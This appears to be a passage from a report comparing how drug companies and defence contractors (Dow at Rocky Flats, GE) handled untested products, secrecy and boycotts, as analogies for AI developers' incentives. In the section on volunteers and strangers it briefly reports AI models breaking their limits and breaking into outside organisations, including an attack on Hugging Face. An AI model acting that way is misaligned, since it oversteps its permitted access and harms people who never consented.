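*Accessibility of trial reports for drugs stalling in development* (Hakala, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2015) estimates that 80–90% of the drugs companies test on people are never licensed. Like unreleased AI models, these drugs can hurt people before they have any buyers. Drug companies need doctors and patients to trust their medicines. If that need made them open about all their work, they would publish results for abandoned drugs about as often as for the drugs they sell. Researchers can check this because many trials are listed in public registers even when the company abandons the drug.

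### Thirteen years to publish a result

In 1980, researchers in Nottingham tested lorcainide, a drug that suppresses irregular heartbeats, on people with suspected heart attacks. Irregular heartbeats are common after a heart attack and often come before death, so cardiologists expected drugs of this kind to save lives. The researchers randomly assigned 48 patients to lorcainide and 47 to a placebo. Serious irregular heartbeats were less common on lorcainide, but nine patients taking it died, compared with one on the placebo.

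John Hampton, the senior researcher, wrote in the James Lind Library, a website on the history of medical testing, that this did not alarm his team because they had designed the trial to measure heart rhythm and it was too small to measure deaths reliably. The overall death rate was about what they expected, and they saw no pattern in the causes of death, so they put the difference down to chance. A later reanalysis in *Outcome based subgroup analysis* shows that chance was a weaker explanation than they assumed. Its p-value of 0.01 means that a drug with no effect on survival would produce a gap this large in only about one trial in a hundred.

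Cowley and colleagues, Hampton among them, finally published the results in 1993. Hampton recalled that his team had sent the paper to The Lancet and then to two or three cardiology journals, which all rejected it immediately. The manufacturer stopped developing lorcainide for commercial reasons unrelated to the trial, and the researchers moved on to other treatments. Other accounts blame the delay on business secrecy, including Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack*, which attributes the silence about such trials to "commercial reasons". Chalmers, the health researcher who had asked Hampton for his account, warned in *The true lorcainide story* (2015) against quick judgments about who is to blame when a trial goes unpublished.

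Lorcainide is therefore a poor example of a company hiding a danger to protect its sales. Once the manufacturer had dropped the drug, nobody had a strong enough reason to publish the result. The manufacturer had no lorcainide customers who might have asked about it, and no law required the company to publish.

The lorcainide result could have helped people who were taking other companies' drugs. Encainide and flecainide, which belong to the same class as lorcainide, both reached the market in the 1980s. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested them on patients who had survived a heart attack, and the investigators stopped both drugs because too many patients were dying. *Mortality and morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo* (1991) reports that 63 of the 755 patients who received one of the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. *Testing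 Treatments* cites an estimate that drugs of this kind caused tens of thousands of early deaths a year in the United States at the peak of their use.

In their 1993 paper, the lorcainide researchers wrote that earlier publication "might have provided an early warning of trouble ahead", a remark quoted in the review *Reporting bias in medical research*. They were right to be cautious, because a trial with ten deaths could not have settled whether such drugs increased deaths, though it would have added weight to other evidence. Hampton describes a 1988 review of 14 trials in which the odds of early death were about a third higher on such drugs, but the difference was not statistically significant. A 1989 review of eight hospital trials did find a significant increase. Chalmers pointed out that doctors kept prescribing the drugs after these reviews, so one more warning might not have changed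 much.

### How often abandoned drugs leave results behind

Hakala and colleagues measured how common secrecy about abandoned drugs is, which one forgotten trial cannot show. They compared 34 stalled drugs, meaning drugs tested in people whose development ended before they were licensed for sale, with 25 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licensed between 2005 and 2009. The stalled drugs had all reached phase III, the large trials that normally come last before a licence, and had no further development activity after 2009. Both groups were for cancer, heart disease or neurological disorders.

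The researchers sampled 81 registered trials of the stalled drugs and 96 of the licensed ones, all of which finished collecting their main data between 2006 and 2008. They searched for published results until June 2014, which gave every trial at least five and a half years to appear in a journal. Results had appeared for 75% of the trials of licensed drugs but only 37% of the trials of stalled drugs. After adjustment for trial size, disease, sponsor and other differences, trials of licensed drugs reached publication at 2.7 times the rate of trials of stalled drugs (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 4.3).

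Even counting results released outside journals, in conference abstracts or the register, 57% of the trials of stalled drugs had no public results, compared with 15% of the trials of licensed drugs. More than 20,000 patients took part in stalled-drug trials whose results never appeared in a journal.

The sample was small and covered three areas of medicine. Some drugs counted as stalled only because nobody had registered recent trials of them, and a few of the missing results may have come out after 2014. The study also left out phase I trials, the small early tests in which people first take a drug.

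Lost sales are only one possible reason for the gap. Journals may be more interested in drugs that doctors can prescribe, and a company that applies for a licence has already analysed its trials for the regulator. American law at the time required companies to post results for approved drugs but not for unapproved ones. The gap was larger among trials funded only by companies, which fits the idea that companies publish when they have something to sell. But it also existed among trials with other funders, so commercial motives cannot explain all of it.

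*Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development* (Carpenter, Lauffenburger, Franklin and co-authors, 2016) used a larger sample and recorded why each drug had failed. It followed 640 drugs that entered late trials between 1998 and 2008. By the end of 2015, 344 had failed, and journals had published the main results for 138 of these (40%). The publication rate was 52% for drugs that did not work well enough, 53% for drugs that proved unsafe, and 8% (six of 74) for drugs that companies dropped for commercial reasons, as happened with lorcainide.

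Companies published results for unsafe drugs as often as for ineffective ones. If they mainly wanted to hide embarrassing results, they would have published least about the unsafe drugs, so indifference seems to be a bigger reason for not publishing than embarrassment. Some drugs dropped for commercial reasons may also have had few results to publish, because a company that runs out of money can abandon a trial halfway.

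Large companies published more often than small ones. This may be partly because small companies accounted for 53 of the 74 commercial failures, which almost never led to a publication, and the publication figures are not adjusted for this. Large companies also have more staff to write papers. Another possible explanation is that a shared brand encourages openness, since large companies usually have other products to protect.

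The newest study covers the early trials that the others missed. In *The insufficient publication of early-phase clinical trials in oncology*, Lucassen, Schutte and colleagues (2026) looked for full results from 57 early trials of cancer drugs that companies had since discontinued and 64 of cancer drugs that the European Union had authorised. They counted either a journal article or a detailed entry in a public register as full results.

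| Study | What it counted | Drugs never sold | Drugs licensed for sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hakala and colleagues | Trials published in a journal | 37% of 81 | 75% of 96 |
| Carpenter and colleagues | Drugs whose main trial results appeared in a journal | 40% of 344 | Not measured; 76–86% of trials in earlier studies |
| Lucassen and colleagues | Early trials with a full article or report | 61% of 57 | 89% of 64 |

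Lucassen and colleagues caution against comparing their two groups directly, because the drugs and trials differed. They could only find registered trials, and American law does not require companies to register phase I trials, so they may have missed many of the most obscure ones. Their figure for unsold drugs is higher than Hakala's, but this does not prove that companies have become more open since Hakala's study, because Lucassen and colleagues counted register entries and looked at a different stage of testing.

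Lucassen's results also bear on whether a brand makes a company more open. Large companies reported early trials of authorised drugs faster than small companies did, but company size made no significant difference for discontinued drugs. This is consistent with reputation encouraging companies to be open only about the products they sell. However, small companies had developed just six of the 31 discontinued drugs, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

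All three studies measure how open companies are about their trials, not how carefully they run them. A company can run a safe trial without publishing it, and a trial published in full may still have injured its volunteers. Evidence about care has to come from the trials themselves, and outsiders have learned most about the ones that went badly wrong.

### London, 2006

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men took part in a trial at Northwick Park Hospital in London. Six became the first people to receive TGN1412, an antibody intended to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases, and the other two received a placebo. TeGenero, a small German company with no products on the market, owned TGN1412 and had hired the contractor Parexel to run the trial.

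TeGenero chose a dose of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. Parexel's staff started the infusions about ten minutes apart. The men began to feel ill roughly an hour after receiving the drug, so all six had received it before any of them had symptoms. TGN1412 activates immune cells called T cells, and in these men the cells released large amounts of signalling chemicals that made several organs fail. All six needed intensive care and survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

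Britain's medicines regulator found some faults in how Parexel ran the trial but concluded that they had not caused the injuries. It blamed an effect of the drug that the animal tests had not predicted. A government-appointed expert group led by the immunologist Gordon Duff looked more closely at the method. The dose was tiny compared with what the monkeys had received, but large enough to occupy most of the drug's targets in a human body. For high-risk drugs, the group recommended starting with the smallest dose likely to have any effect in people and giving it to one volunteer before the rest.

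Duff's group also heard about an unpublished study from about ten years earlier, in which one volunteer fell ill after receiving an antibody that acted in a partly similar way. TeGenero's staff and the officials who approved the trial had no chance to consider that study, though, as with lorcainide, nobody can know whether publishing it would have changed what happened later.

TeGenero filed for insolvency in July 2006. Its investors had staked their money largely on one drug, which was worth very little after the accident. The company had no customers whose reaction could have caused this. Because of the insolvency, the injured men could expect little compensation from the company beyond its insurance.

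### Rennes, 2016

The Portuguese company Bial had sold medicines for decades, including a licensed epilepsy drug. In 2015 it hired the French contractor Biotrial to test BIA 10-2474, a possible treatment for nerve pain, on healthy volunteers in Rennes. After one of them died, the French medicines regulator, ANSM, asked an independent expert committee to find out why.

ANSM's *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee (TSSC)* (2016) describes a trial that started carefully. The first volunteers took a single dose of 0.25 milligrams, equivalent to about one four-hundredth of the highest dose that had caused animals no visible harm. At each new dose level in the single-dose part, two people went first, one of them on placebo. This was more cautious than the London trial, but European guidance had become stricter in 2007.

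In the next part of the trial, successive groups of volunteers took the drug every day, at doses of 2.5, 5, 10, 20 and then 50 milligrams. BIA 10-2474 blocks an enzyme called FAAH. Judging from the animal tests, blocking it completely in people should have taken between 10 and 40 milligrams, but in the volunteers 5 milligrams was almost enough. Larger doses could hardly block the enzyme any further, but they could affect other parts of the brain. The committee thought Bial and Biotrial should have revised their plan when they saw this. The companies went on to 50 milligrams and had planned a final group at 100.

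The committee also criticised the jump from 20 to 50 milligrams, because each earlier step had only doubled the dose. When the 50-milligram group started, the latest measurements of how the drug built up in the body came from the 10-milligram group. Waiting for the 20-milligram group's results would have delayed the trial but might have shown that the drug was starting to accumulate.

Six people in the last group received the drug at the same time. On the evening of 10 January 2016, after the fifth daily dose, one man went to hospital seriously ill. At eight the next morning, Biotrial gave the other five their sixth dose. The first man suffered brain death within days. Four of the others developed neurological symptoms, and two of them still had trouble with memory or coordination when they left hospital. The remaining volunteer reported no symptoms.

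ANSM's experts thought the drug had most likely attached to other structures in the brain, helped by the high, repeated doses. They found nothing in the animal data that should have prevented the trial. This was being debated in France because the newspaper Le Figaro had reported that dogs died or suffered nerve damage in the animal tests, according to CenterWatch's *Trial volunteer death throws spotlight on disclosure*.

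A separate inquiry by the French social affairs inspectorate dealt with how the companies had behaved. Its authors, d'Autume and Duhamel (2016), in *Enquête sur des incidents graves* ("Inquiry into serious incidents"), concluded that the trial plan broke no rules and that the regulator had been entitled to approve it. But they found three major failings after the first volunteer fell ill:

- Biotrial gave the next dose without finding out how he was, although it had recognised that the drug might be responsible.
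- It did not tell the other volunteers about his condition or ask them again for their consent, as French law required.
- The two companies told the health authorities only on 14 January, four days after he went to hospital.

The inspectors held Bial responsible for the late report and for choosing the 50-milligram dose without enough caution. The inspectors also criticised the lack of closer monitoring for the remaining volunteers, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Biotrial criticised over fatal Phase I study by France's social affairs inspectorate* (2016). When the preliminary findings came out in February, Biotrial had said the alleged failings were "in no way the cause" of the injuries, and Bial had stressed that its protocol complied with the law, according to AFP's *'Major shortcomings' in French drug trial death lab* (2016).

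The known consequences came mostly from public authorities. PMLive reported that France's health minister threatened to suspend Biotrial's licence unless it produced a plan to prevent another accident. The minister also announced tighter rules for trials. The European Medicines Agency revised its guidance in 2017. BIA 10-2474 never reached the market. Bial stayed in business, and the European Commission licensed its new drug for Parkinson's disease in June 2016, five months after the death. No published figures show whether doctors or patients turned away from Bial's other medicines.

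Having customers did not make Bial forthcoming about the trial either. The German medical site DocCheck complained that Bial had promised transparency but released no data. French officials also refused to give details of the trial they had approved. The public first saw the trial documents when Le Figaro published them on its website.

### Why one accident each proves little

Bial's accident seems at first to count against the idea that a company with customers to lose handles its unsold products carefully. Bial had far more sales at stake than TeGenero, and its trial still ended in a death. On the morning of 11 January, its staff and contractor made a serious mistake that they could have avoided by telephoning the hospital.

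But one accident at each kind of company doesn't show how often such companies have accidents. Suppose that, over the same period, established sellers had run 5,000 first tests of drugs in people and small companies without products had run 1,000. With one accident each, the sellers' rate would be a fifth of the small companies'. If the numbers of tests were reversed, it would be five times as high. Even if the totals were known, one more accident in either group would double that group's rate.

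The two drugs also carried different risks, since TGN1412 injured people at the first dose and BIA 10-2474 only after several days. The trials took place in different countries, ten years apart, and regulators had learned from TeGenero's trial before Bial's began. Any of these differences could matter more than whether the company had a product to sell.

TeGenero also faced commercial pressure. Its future depended on one main drug, so a failed trial could destroy the company, whereas Bial could abandon BIA 10-2474 and carry on. A company without customers may therefore have a strong reason to avoid an accident, as long as its investors would punish one, but it may also need results before its money runs out. An AI laboratory that is funded by investors and sells nothing could have similarly mixed motives.

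The contractors that dosed and monitored the volunteers, Parexel and Biotrial, worked for drug companies, which want trials to be fast as well as reliable. DocCheck raised the possibility that Biotrial had tried to save time in order to start the next phase sooner, but neither French inquiry established this. ANSM's experts recommended putting the safety of volunteers before "any practical, economic or regulatory considerations", and they criticized the dosing largely for moving on before the results were available.

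### The law before a drug is sold

Regulators oversee the safety of unsold drugs directly instead of relying on companies' concern for their reputations. Before testing a new drug on people in the United States, a company must send the FDA its animal data, manufacturing details and trial plan. It can start after 30 days unless the FDA objects. An ethics board must also approve the plan and the information that volunteers receive. These duties apply whether or not the company ever sells a drug, so TeGenero would have faced the same basic rules as Bial.

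European countries also require official permission and an ethics review. Bial applied to ANSM on 30 April 2015 and received permission on 26 June, after ANSM asked several times for more information. The ethics committee questioned how volunteers would be chosen and what they would be told about rising doses. D'Autume and Duhamel regretted that the final plan did not take more account of these questions, and that neither ANSM nor the committee had commented on how the doses would rise.

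Once a trial has started, the company must report serious and unexpected reactions that the drug may have caused. In the United States it normally has 15 days, or seven if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening. French law also required companies to tell the regulator "without delay" about new facts affecting safety, including a decision to stop giving the drug. The inspectors conceded that the rules on this were vague. One purpose of such reports is to let the authorities protect people in other trials of similar drugs, which the company and its volunteers may not know about.

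A 2007 US law required companies to post summary results of most later-stage trials on the public register ClinicalTrials.gov, but in practice this applied only to approved products. A rule that took effect in January 2017 extended the requirement to unapproved products. Phase I trials remained exempt, so the rule would not have covered the trials in which TGN1412 and BIA 10-2474 injured people.

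European rules had a similar gap. The older EU register did not require companies to post results of phase I trials in adults. Newer rules require a summary of results for trials in the European Union, normally within a year of the trial's end. But Hakala and colleagues noted that these rules, as originally written, required companies to publish the much longer clinical study reports only if they applied to sell the drug.

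Companies often fail to meet these duties on time. Studies cited by Lucassen and colleagues found that between 49.5% and 77.5% of trials in the EU and US registers had reported their results by the legal deadline. In their own sample, 77% of the early trials of discontinued cancer drugs had no full results a year after closing, and 40% still had none after five years. Some of these were phase I trials, which the American duty doesn't cover, so the sample doesn't show how often companies broke the law.

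Drug companies had depended on the trust of doctors and patients for generations, yet they left most trials of stalled drugs in Hakala's sample unpublished. The American government extended the duty to report results to unapproved drugs after researchers and patients' advocates had complained about missing results for years, and there is no sign that companies had been losing sales over the missing results.

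### From volunteers to strangers

A drug company needs a regulator's permission before it gives a new drug to people for the first time, but an AI developer can let its engineers use a new model without such permission, even if it expects the model to be much more capable than the last.

Consent is the biggest difference between drug trials and tests of AI models. The men harmed in London and Rennes had agreed to take an experimental drug. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and neither had the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into. Employees who work with a new model are closer to volunteers because they know it is unfinished, but they can't consent for strangers whose computers it might attack.

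Consent also depends on information. The remaining volunteers did not know how ill the first man was when Biotrial gave them the sixth dose, so their original agreement was no longer enough. A business customer that gives an AI agent access to its systems may be in a similar position if the developer has seen a related model break its limits and has not disclosed it.

The number of people at risk also differs. Ninety people received BIA 10-2474, and six received TGN1412. A drug of this kind can poison only the people who take it, but an AI model that reaches the internet or is copied by thieves can harm people who never used it.

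Small trials can easily miss serious harms, however. If a drug seriously harmed one person in a hundred, a group of six volunteers would have only about a 6% chance of including such a case. Drug developers therefore start with a few people and involve more as they learn. AI developers could likewise give a new model to a small team first, with limited access to company systems, and expand its use only after examining the records. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview was a short version of this. The failure in Rennes suggests that such steps help only if someone checks the results of each step before starting the next.

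A stalled drug usually stops being useful to its owner, but a company can keep using an AI model it doesn't sell. The company can therefore profit from the model, which Bial could not do with BIA 10-2474, and it may want to keep the details from rivals for longer. People outside the company also remain exposed for as long as the model is in use. For both reasons, the drug studies may understate how much secrecy to expect around internal models.

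Models from different laboratories can have similar weaknesses, just as lorcainide shared a danger with encainide and flecainide, so one laboratory can learn from another's failure. AI companies have sometimes shared failures faster than drug companies did. Anthropic disclosed its own models' break-ins nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, while the lorcainide result took 13 years to reach the people who could have used it. But OpenAI's failure had a victim that could detect and announce the attack, whereas the deaths in Nottingham looked to everyone involved like ordinary deaths after a heart attack.

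Drug law also gives companies a reason to be careful that AI developers mostly lack. A company that hopes to sell a drug must eventually convince a regulator with records of its trials, and the same regulator will judge its later products. The company therefore has a reputation to protect with officials, who can see far more than its customers can. But official permission does not guarantee that a trial is safe. A regulator and an ethics committee both examined the plan for the Rennes trial, and neither objected to how the doses would rise.

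## Dow Chemical and General Electric: consumer brands in weapons work

Unlike drug companies, which hope to sell what they test on people, Dow Chemical and General Electric (GE) did work for the US military that they could not sell to consumers. They also sold plastic wrap and light bulbs to millions of households. Campaigners tried to use those household products as leverage, boycotting Dow over napalm in the late 1960s and GE over nuclear weapons from 1986 to 1993. During the napalm boycott, Dow was also running a government plutonium plant where leaking waste had contaminated land outside the site without the public knowing.

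### Napalm and plastic wrap

Napalm is a jellied fuel that sticks to whatever it hits and keeps burning. In 1965 the US Air Force wanted a new version containing polystyrene, a plastic that Dow made in large quantities, and Dow won a contract to supply it for the war in Vietnam. According to *Ethical Responsibilities in Military-Related Work* (Contakes and Jashinsky, 2016), the work employed ten people and brought in about 0.25% of Dow's revenue. None of the three men who ran the company knew about it when the protests began.

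One of the three was Dow's president, Doan (1967). In *Dow Will Direct Its Efforts Toward a Better Tomorrow*, he put napalm at less than 0.5% of sales in 1966, or about $5 million, and about half that share in 1967. He said its share of profits was even smaller, although Contakes and Jashinsky warn that such figures may understate what Dow earned from napalm.

Protesters picketed Dow's offices and called for a boycott of Saran Wrap, its most popular product. The Pop History Dig, a history website, counts more than 200 major demonstrations against Dow at American universities between 1966 and 1970. One at the University of Wisconsin in October 1967 put 47 students and 19 police officers in hospital. Dow started a newsletter called "Napalm News" to tell its recruiters where to expect trouble.

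The organisers argued, in a plan reproduced in the Satyagraha Foundation's *Nonviolent Program to Stop Napalm Production*, that Dow would never sacrifice 1% of its profits to keep 0.5%, and that its managers would "stop the minute they think it costs them money". By this reasoning, the boycott did not need to be large. If consumer goods made up a tenth of Dow's sales and had the same profit margin as napalm, a boycott that cut consumer sales by 5% would have cost Dow as much as it earned from napalm in 1966.

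Doan reported that Dow could "detect no effect on our sales". Job interviews were up on the previous year, and TIME's *Students* also found that Dow was hiring graduates at about its usual pace. Some shareholders had sold their stock in protest, but Doan could not gauge the effect. He had an interest in telling protesters that they were failing. As with the ChatGPT boycott of 2026, total sales could have hidden a small loss. Dow sold more than 800 products, mostly to other industries, so shoppers could boycott only a few of them.

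The protests reached Dow's directors, who spent two days of a 1967 board meeting on whether making napalm was moral. They decided to continue because they believed the company owed American soldiers the weapons they needed. A group of doctors who owned a few Dow shares then tried to put a napalm ban to a shareholder vote. In *Medical Committee for Human Rights v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1970), a federal appeals court cited repeated statements by Dow's managers that they were making napalm in spite of business considerations. The managers said napalm earned little and damaged the company's image and recruitment.

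The boycott's organisers had assumed that managers care only about money, as they do in Klein and Leffler's model. If Dow's managers meant what they said, they accepted a commercial cost for something they believed in. Conviction probably made Anthropic more cautious, but it helped Dow's managers resist customers who wanted them to stop their weapons work.

Dow's napalm contract expired in May 1969, but hardly anyone noticed until November, when TIME's *Corporations* reported that students at Notre Dame had just locked up a Dow recruiter over a product the company no longer made. Another company had underbid Dow. Dow officials said they would bid again, but the company never made napalm for the military after that. Some people suspected that Dow had deliberately bid too high so that it could stop without appearing to surrender, but Contakes and Jashinsky found no evidence for this in the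 company's official history. If Dow had given up napalm to win back customers, it would also have had good reason to tell them.

Shareholders finally voted on the doctors' proposal in 1971, and less than 3% of those voting supported it, according to the U.S. Supreme Court. The vote is a poor measure of opinion during the protests because Dow had stopped making napalm two years earlier.

The damage to Dow's name lasted longer than the contract. Doan admitted in 1967 that the company might be losing outstanding future scientists without knowing it. In the mid-1980s, after further controversies over the herbicide Agent Orange and dioxin pollution, Dow spent more than $50 million on advertisements, many showing idealistic graduates on their way to jobs at the company. The advertisements suggest that Dow's managers were worried about recruits as well as shoppers.

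### Fires and leaking drums at Rocky Flats

Rocky Flats was a government-owned factory about 16 miles from downtown Denver, where workers shaped plutonium into parts for nuclear bombs. Dow ran it from 1951 to 1975 for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency in charge of nuclear weapons production. The public knew about the plant but knew much less about its accidents. The Denver Post had announced the plant in 1951, and at least one pamphlet against Dow listed it among the company's military work.

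Colorado's health department later ran a study, funded by the federal Department of Energy, to reconstruct what had escaped from the plant. ChemRisk's *Task 3&4 Final Draft Report* (1992), part of that project, cites plant records of 623 reportable fires between 1955 and 1974. Most were small. Plutonium shavings can ignite in air, and 62% of the fires broke out in areas where staff processed the metal.

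On the night of 11 September 1957, plutonium scraps caught fire in a glove box, a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves for handling dangerous material. Carbon dioxide extinguishers had no effect. Staff turned the ventilation fans up to high speed, which probably drew the fire towards the filters meant to stop plutonium escaping outdoors, and the filters burned. Dow's investigators later wrote that people had known for some time that the filters were flammable, but that no others on the market trapped contamination well enough.

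Local people did not hear about this fire until 1970, according to the Rocky Flats Nuclear Guardianship's *Rocky Flats History* (2014). The fire may have done them little harm. *Plutonium releases from the 1957 fire at Rocky Flats* estimates that the most exposed person outside the plant received about 1.3 millirem, roughly what an American gets from natural sources in a day or two. But the estimate of how much plutonium escaped is uncertain by a factor of about a hundred.

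A slower accident released far more plutonium. In July 1958 Dow began storing drums of waste oil outdoors, most of them contaminated with plutonium. By 1967 there were about 5,240 drums. About 420 leaked, and about 5,000 gallons of oil containing an estimated 86 grams of plutonium soaked into the ground. Dow removed the drums in 1967 and 1968, which exposed the soil, and strong winds blew some of it off the site. Workers finished covering the area with asphalt in November 1969. ChemRisk quotes a statement attributed to the Department of Energy that these drums were the source of 99% of the plutonium that ever left the plant.

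Dow had known about the leaks for years. In 1970 it told Colorado's health director that it had realised in 1964 that a few drums were leaking. In 1971 a committee of Dow staff reported that the first leak was discovered in 1959.

### How outsiders found the plutonium

On 11 May 1969 a second large fire spread through hundreds of connected glove boxes. Twelve years after the first disaster, the building had about 100,000 square feet of open space with no automatic sprinklers or other built-in fire suppression. The fire took more than four hours to control and did enormous damage, but nearly all the plutonium stayed inside the building.

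Edward Martell, a radiochemist at a research centre in Colorado, feared that some of it had blown towards Denver. He asked the plant's officials to test the soil outside the fence. When they refused, he and a colleague, Stuart Poet, collected their own samples and found plutonium. Plant officials said it could not have come from the May fire.

The Atomic Energy Commission's own laboratory then took samples at 33 sites up to 40 miles away. Its report, *Plutonium in Soil Around the Rocky Flats Plant* (1970), confirmed that plutonium from Rocky Flats had spread outside the site. The worst places had over a thousand times as much as fallout from weapons tests would explain. The laboratory considered the leaking drums the likely source, which supported the plant officials' account. The plutonium lay to the east, in the direction of the prevailing wind, but the wind on the day of the fire had blown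 a different way.

The fire had released almost nothing, but it was big enough to make Martell look for contamination, and he found some from a leak that had not made the news. The state health department and the AEC's laboratory both began regular monitoring around the plant in 1969 and 1970. Outside scrutiny did more to inform the public about the contamination than to speed up the repair, because Dow's engineers had already proposed covering the soil in 1968, before Martell took any samples.

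### Hazard or visibility

Dow's customers would probably have protested more about napalm than about Rocky Flats even if they had been perfectly informed about both, because napalm did far more harm. The military used it to burn people, while a later state study judged the risk to the public from Rocky Flats to be low, according to High Country News. Napalm was also more visible, since magazines and television showed children with napalm burns while the accidents at Rocky Flats were secret. But because the harms were so unequal, the contrast doesn't show that customers responded differently because of what they could see.

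The events of 1970 are a better test because the contamination became public then, long after the drums had leaked. If customers had been silent only because they didn't know, some should have turned against Dow at that point. No consumer boycott over Rocky Flats is known to have followed, even though the napalm protests had just made Dow famous and shown people which products to avoid. Publicity was probably necessary for a boycott but not sufficient.

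This fits the event studies of harm to third parties, but napalm also harmed third parties, and many people protested against it. They could see its victims in photographs, they objected to the war in which the military used it, and Dow could have stopped making it. Nobody could photograph a slightly higher risk of cancer near Denver, and by 1970 it was too late to reverse any decision about the drums.

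### The raid, the fine and the bill

Rockwell International, an aerospace and electronics company that sold little to households, took over the plant in 1975. FBI agents raided it in June 1989 and found that workers had mishandled radioactive waste for years and that some of it had reached nearby soil and groundwater, according to the Tenth Circuit's opinion in *Cook v. Rockwell International* (2015). The government stopped making bomb parts there. Rockwell pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten environmental crimes and paid an $18.5 million fine.

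People who owned land nearby had sued Dow and Rockwell in 1990. They waited 15 years for a trial, which they won. The court awarded them $926 million, 50 times Rockwell's fine. The award consisted of about $177 million in compensation, $200 million in punitive damages and $549 million in interest. An appeals court overturned the judgment in 2010 but revived part of the case in 2015, and the companies settled the following year for $375 million.

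Dow did not expect to pay for any of this itself. After the 2015 ruling, its spokeswoman, Rachelle Schikorra, said the Department of Energy had indemnified the company, or promised to cover its legal losses, because it had run Rocky Flats under a government contract. Legal costs and judgments would therefore have "no financial impact on Dow", according to RT Specialty's *Appeals Court Backs Claim under State Law in Colorado’s Rocky Flats Case*. Taxpayers, including those who lived near the plant, would pay for the damage done by two private companies. The criminal fine was a separate matter between Rockwell and the government.

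### One customer that wanted bombs

Secrecy at Rocky Flats kept information from shoppers but not from the plant's only customer, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), to which Dow had to report serious accidents. ChemRisk searched classified and unclassified records and found no major releases beyond those already known to the authorities or the public.

A single customer with this much information could in principle discipline a company better than millions of shoppers could, because it could inspect the plant, demand repairs and cancel the contract. But the AEC mainly wanted bomb parts. The Department of Energy's *Rocky Flats Site Colorado History Documents* acknowledge that the urgency of the arms race made weapons production a national priority, and that cleanup mostly meant responding to mistakes and leaking containers.

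This affected how safely Dow handled the drums of contaminated oil. In 1960 its staff built equipment to purify the oil, which would have emptied the drums, but they used surplus steel parts because they were short of time and money. The equipment began to corrode within weeks, and they abandoned it after four months. A replacement did not start emptying the field until 1967. Rocky Flats cut corners to save time even though no consumers were waiting for its products, so pressure to hurry can come from a government as well as from a market.

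The AEC was the plant's customer and owner, and it was also responsible for the plant's safety, so it was supervising itself. After Congress and President Nixon created stronger environmental regulators, weapons plants claimed to be exempt from them, according to *Rocky Flats Nuclear Facility*. A different part of the government, which did not need the plant's products, carried out the 1989 raid.

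Indemnity weakened the remaining pressure, which came from lawsuits. Suppose a $5 million safeguard would remove a 10% chance of an accident that does $100 million of damage to the neighbours. A company liable for the damage would buy the safeguard, because it would avoid paying $10 million in damages on average. A fully indemnified company wouldn't pay those damages anyway, so the safeguard would save it nothing. It might still buy the safeguard if the government reimbursed the cost, but then the government would in effect be making the decision.

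Without such promises, a company might refuse to handle plutonium if one accident could bankrupt it. Victims are also more likely to be paid by a government than by a ruined contractor. A government could keep these benefits and still give the company some incentive to be careful by making it pay the first part of any claim, or by refusing to cover reckless conduct.

### The boycott of General Electric

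INFACT, a campaign group now called Corporate Accountability, was already known for a six-year boycott of Nestlé. It launched a boycott of GE on 12 June 1986 with the support of labour unions, religious groups and health associations. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boycott Launched to Halt GE Nuclear Arms Production*, the group wanted GE to stop making nuclear weapons and to do less to promote them.

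GE was a natural target for a boycott. It had worked on nuclear weapons since the Second World War, and Multinational Monitor's *General Electric* (1988) described it as the largest consumer-products company doing military work for the Pentagon. Campaigners who had no way to boycott bomb components could buy another company's light bulbs instead.

By January 1989 more than 270,000 people had signed pledges, according to Multinational Monitor's *The Dark Side of GE* (1989). INFACT estimated that over three million were taking part in the boycott, but nobody could verify this. GE's ownership of the television network NBC also gave it an unusual advantage in limiting publicity. A contributor to *The GE Boycott*, published by the media watchdog FAIR, recalled that an employee of an NBC programme said "We can't do that one" when told that the country's biggest boycott was against GE.

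INFACT later concentrated on hospitals, which buy expensive scanners from a few suppliers. It worked with Catholic women's communities that had ties to hospitals. One cancelled scanner order could cost GE more than thousands of households switching light bulb brands, and a hospital run by a religious order might have ethical reasons to cancel. The strategy resembles pressure on an AI company from its large business customers, except that these hospitals acted for moral reasons rather than to protect themselves.

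Corporate Accountability claims in *Boycott Stops GE's Nuclear Weapons Business* that GE lost more than $100 million in medical equipment sales. In an interview for Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Compelling a Corporation to End Its Involvement in Nuclear Weapons Production*, the group's representative put the loss at more than $50 million. Both statements could be true because each figure is a minimum, but no known independent count supports either.

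Even the larger figure comes to about $15 million a year over the nearly seven years of the boycott. If GE made ten cents of profit on each dollar of sales, it lost about $1.5 million in profit a year. That could justify dropping a very small product, but hardly a business that another company was willing to buy for billions. The boycott could still have influenced GE if its managers feared larger losses later or disliked the publicity. *Deadly Deception*, a documentary against GE's weapons work, won an Academy Award during the campaign.

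### Why GE sold

GE announced in November 1992 that it would sell its aerospace business to Martin Marietta, a weapons and space company, for $3.05 billion. The sale closed the following April, and INFACT declared victory and ended the boycott. GE called the sale a "business decision".

Kramer (1992), in *Aerospace Unit Sale Illustrates GE's Modus Operandi*, reported that the announcement of the sale surprised industry analysts but that people who followed GE found it entirely consistent with the company's approach. Under chief executive Jack Welch, GE regularly sold businesses that did not meet its criteria. The Soviet Union had collapsed a year earlier, and American military spending was falling. Ford had sold its aerospace business in 1990, and IBM sold its main military unit in 1994. Martin Marietta merged with Lockheed in 1995 to form Lockheed Martin.

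These conditions would probably have made GE consider a sale even without a boycott. GE also sold much more than the campaign had asked for, since the aerospace business made satellites and radar as well as nuclear weapons parts. If GE had mainly wanted to placate customers, it could have dropped the nuclear work and kept the rest. Still, the boycott may have made GE less willing to keep the business or affected when it sold. Nobody can rule this out without records of the managers' discussions.

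The campaign's own descriptions vary. On one page, Corporate Accountability writes that GE "caved". *The Military Industrial Complex and Corporate Accountability* (Hartung 2024), a later paper written with the group's staff, claims more modestly that the boycott "helped secure" the end of GE's nuclear weapons work. Even the modest claim is hard to prove, but it fits the facts better.

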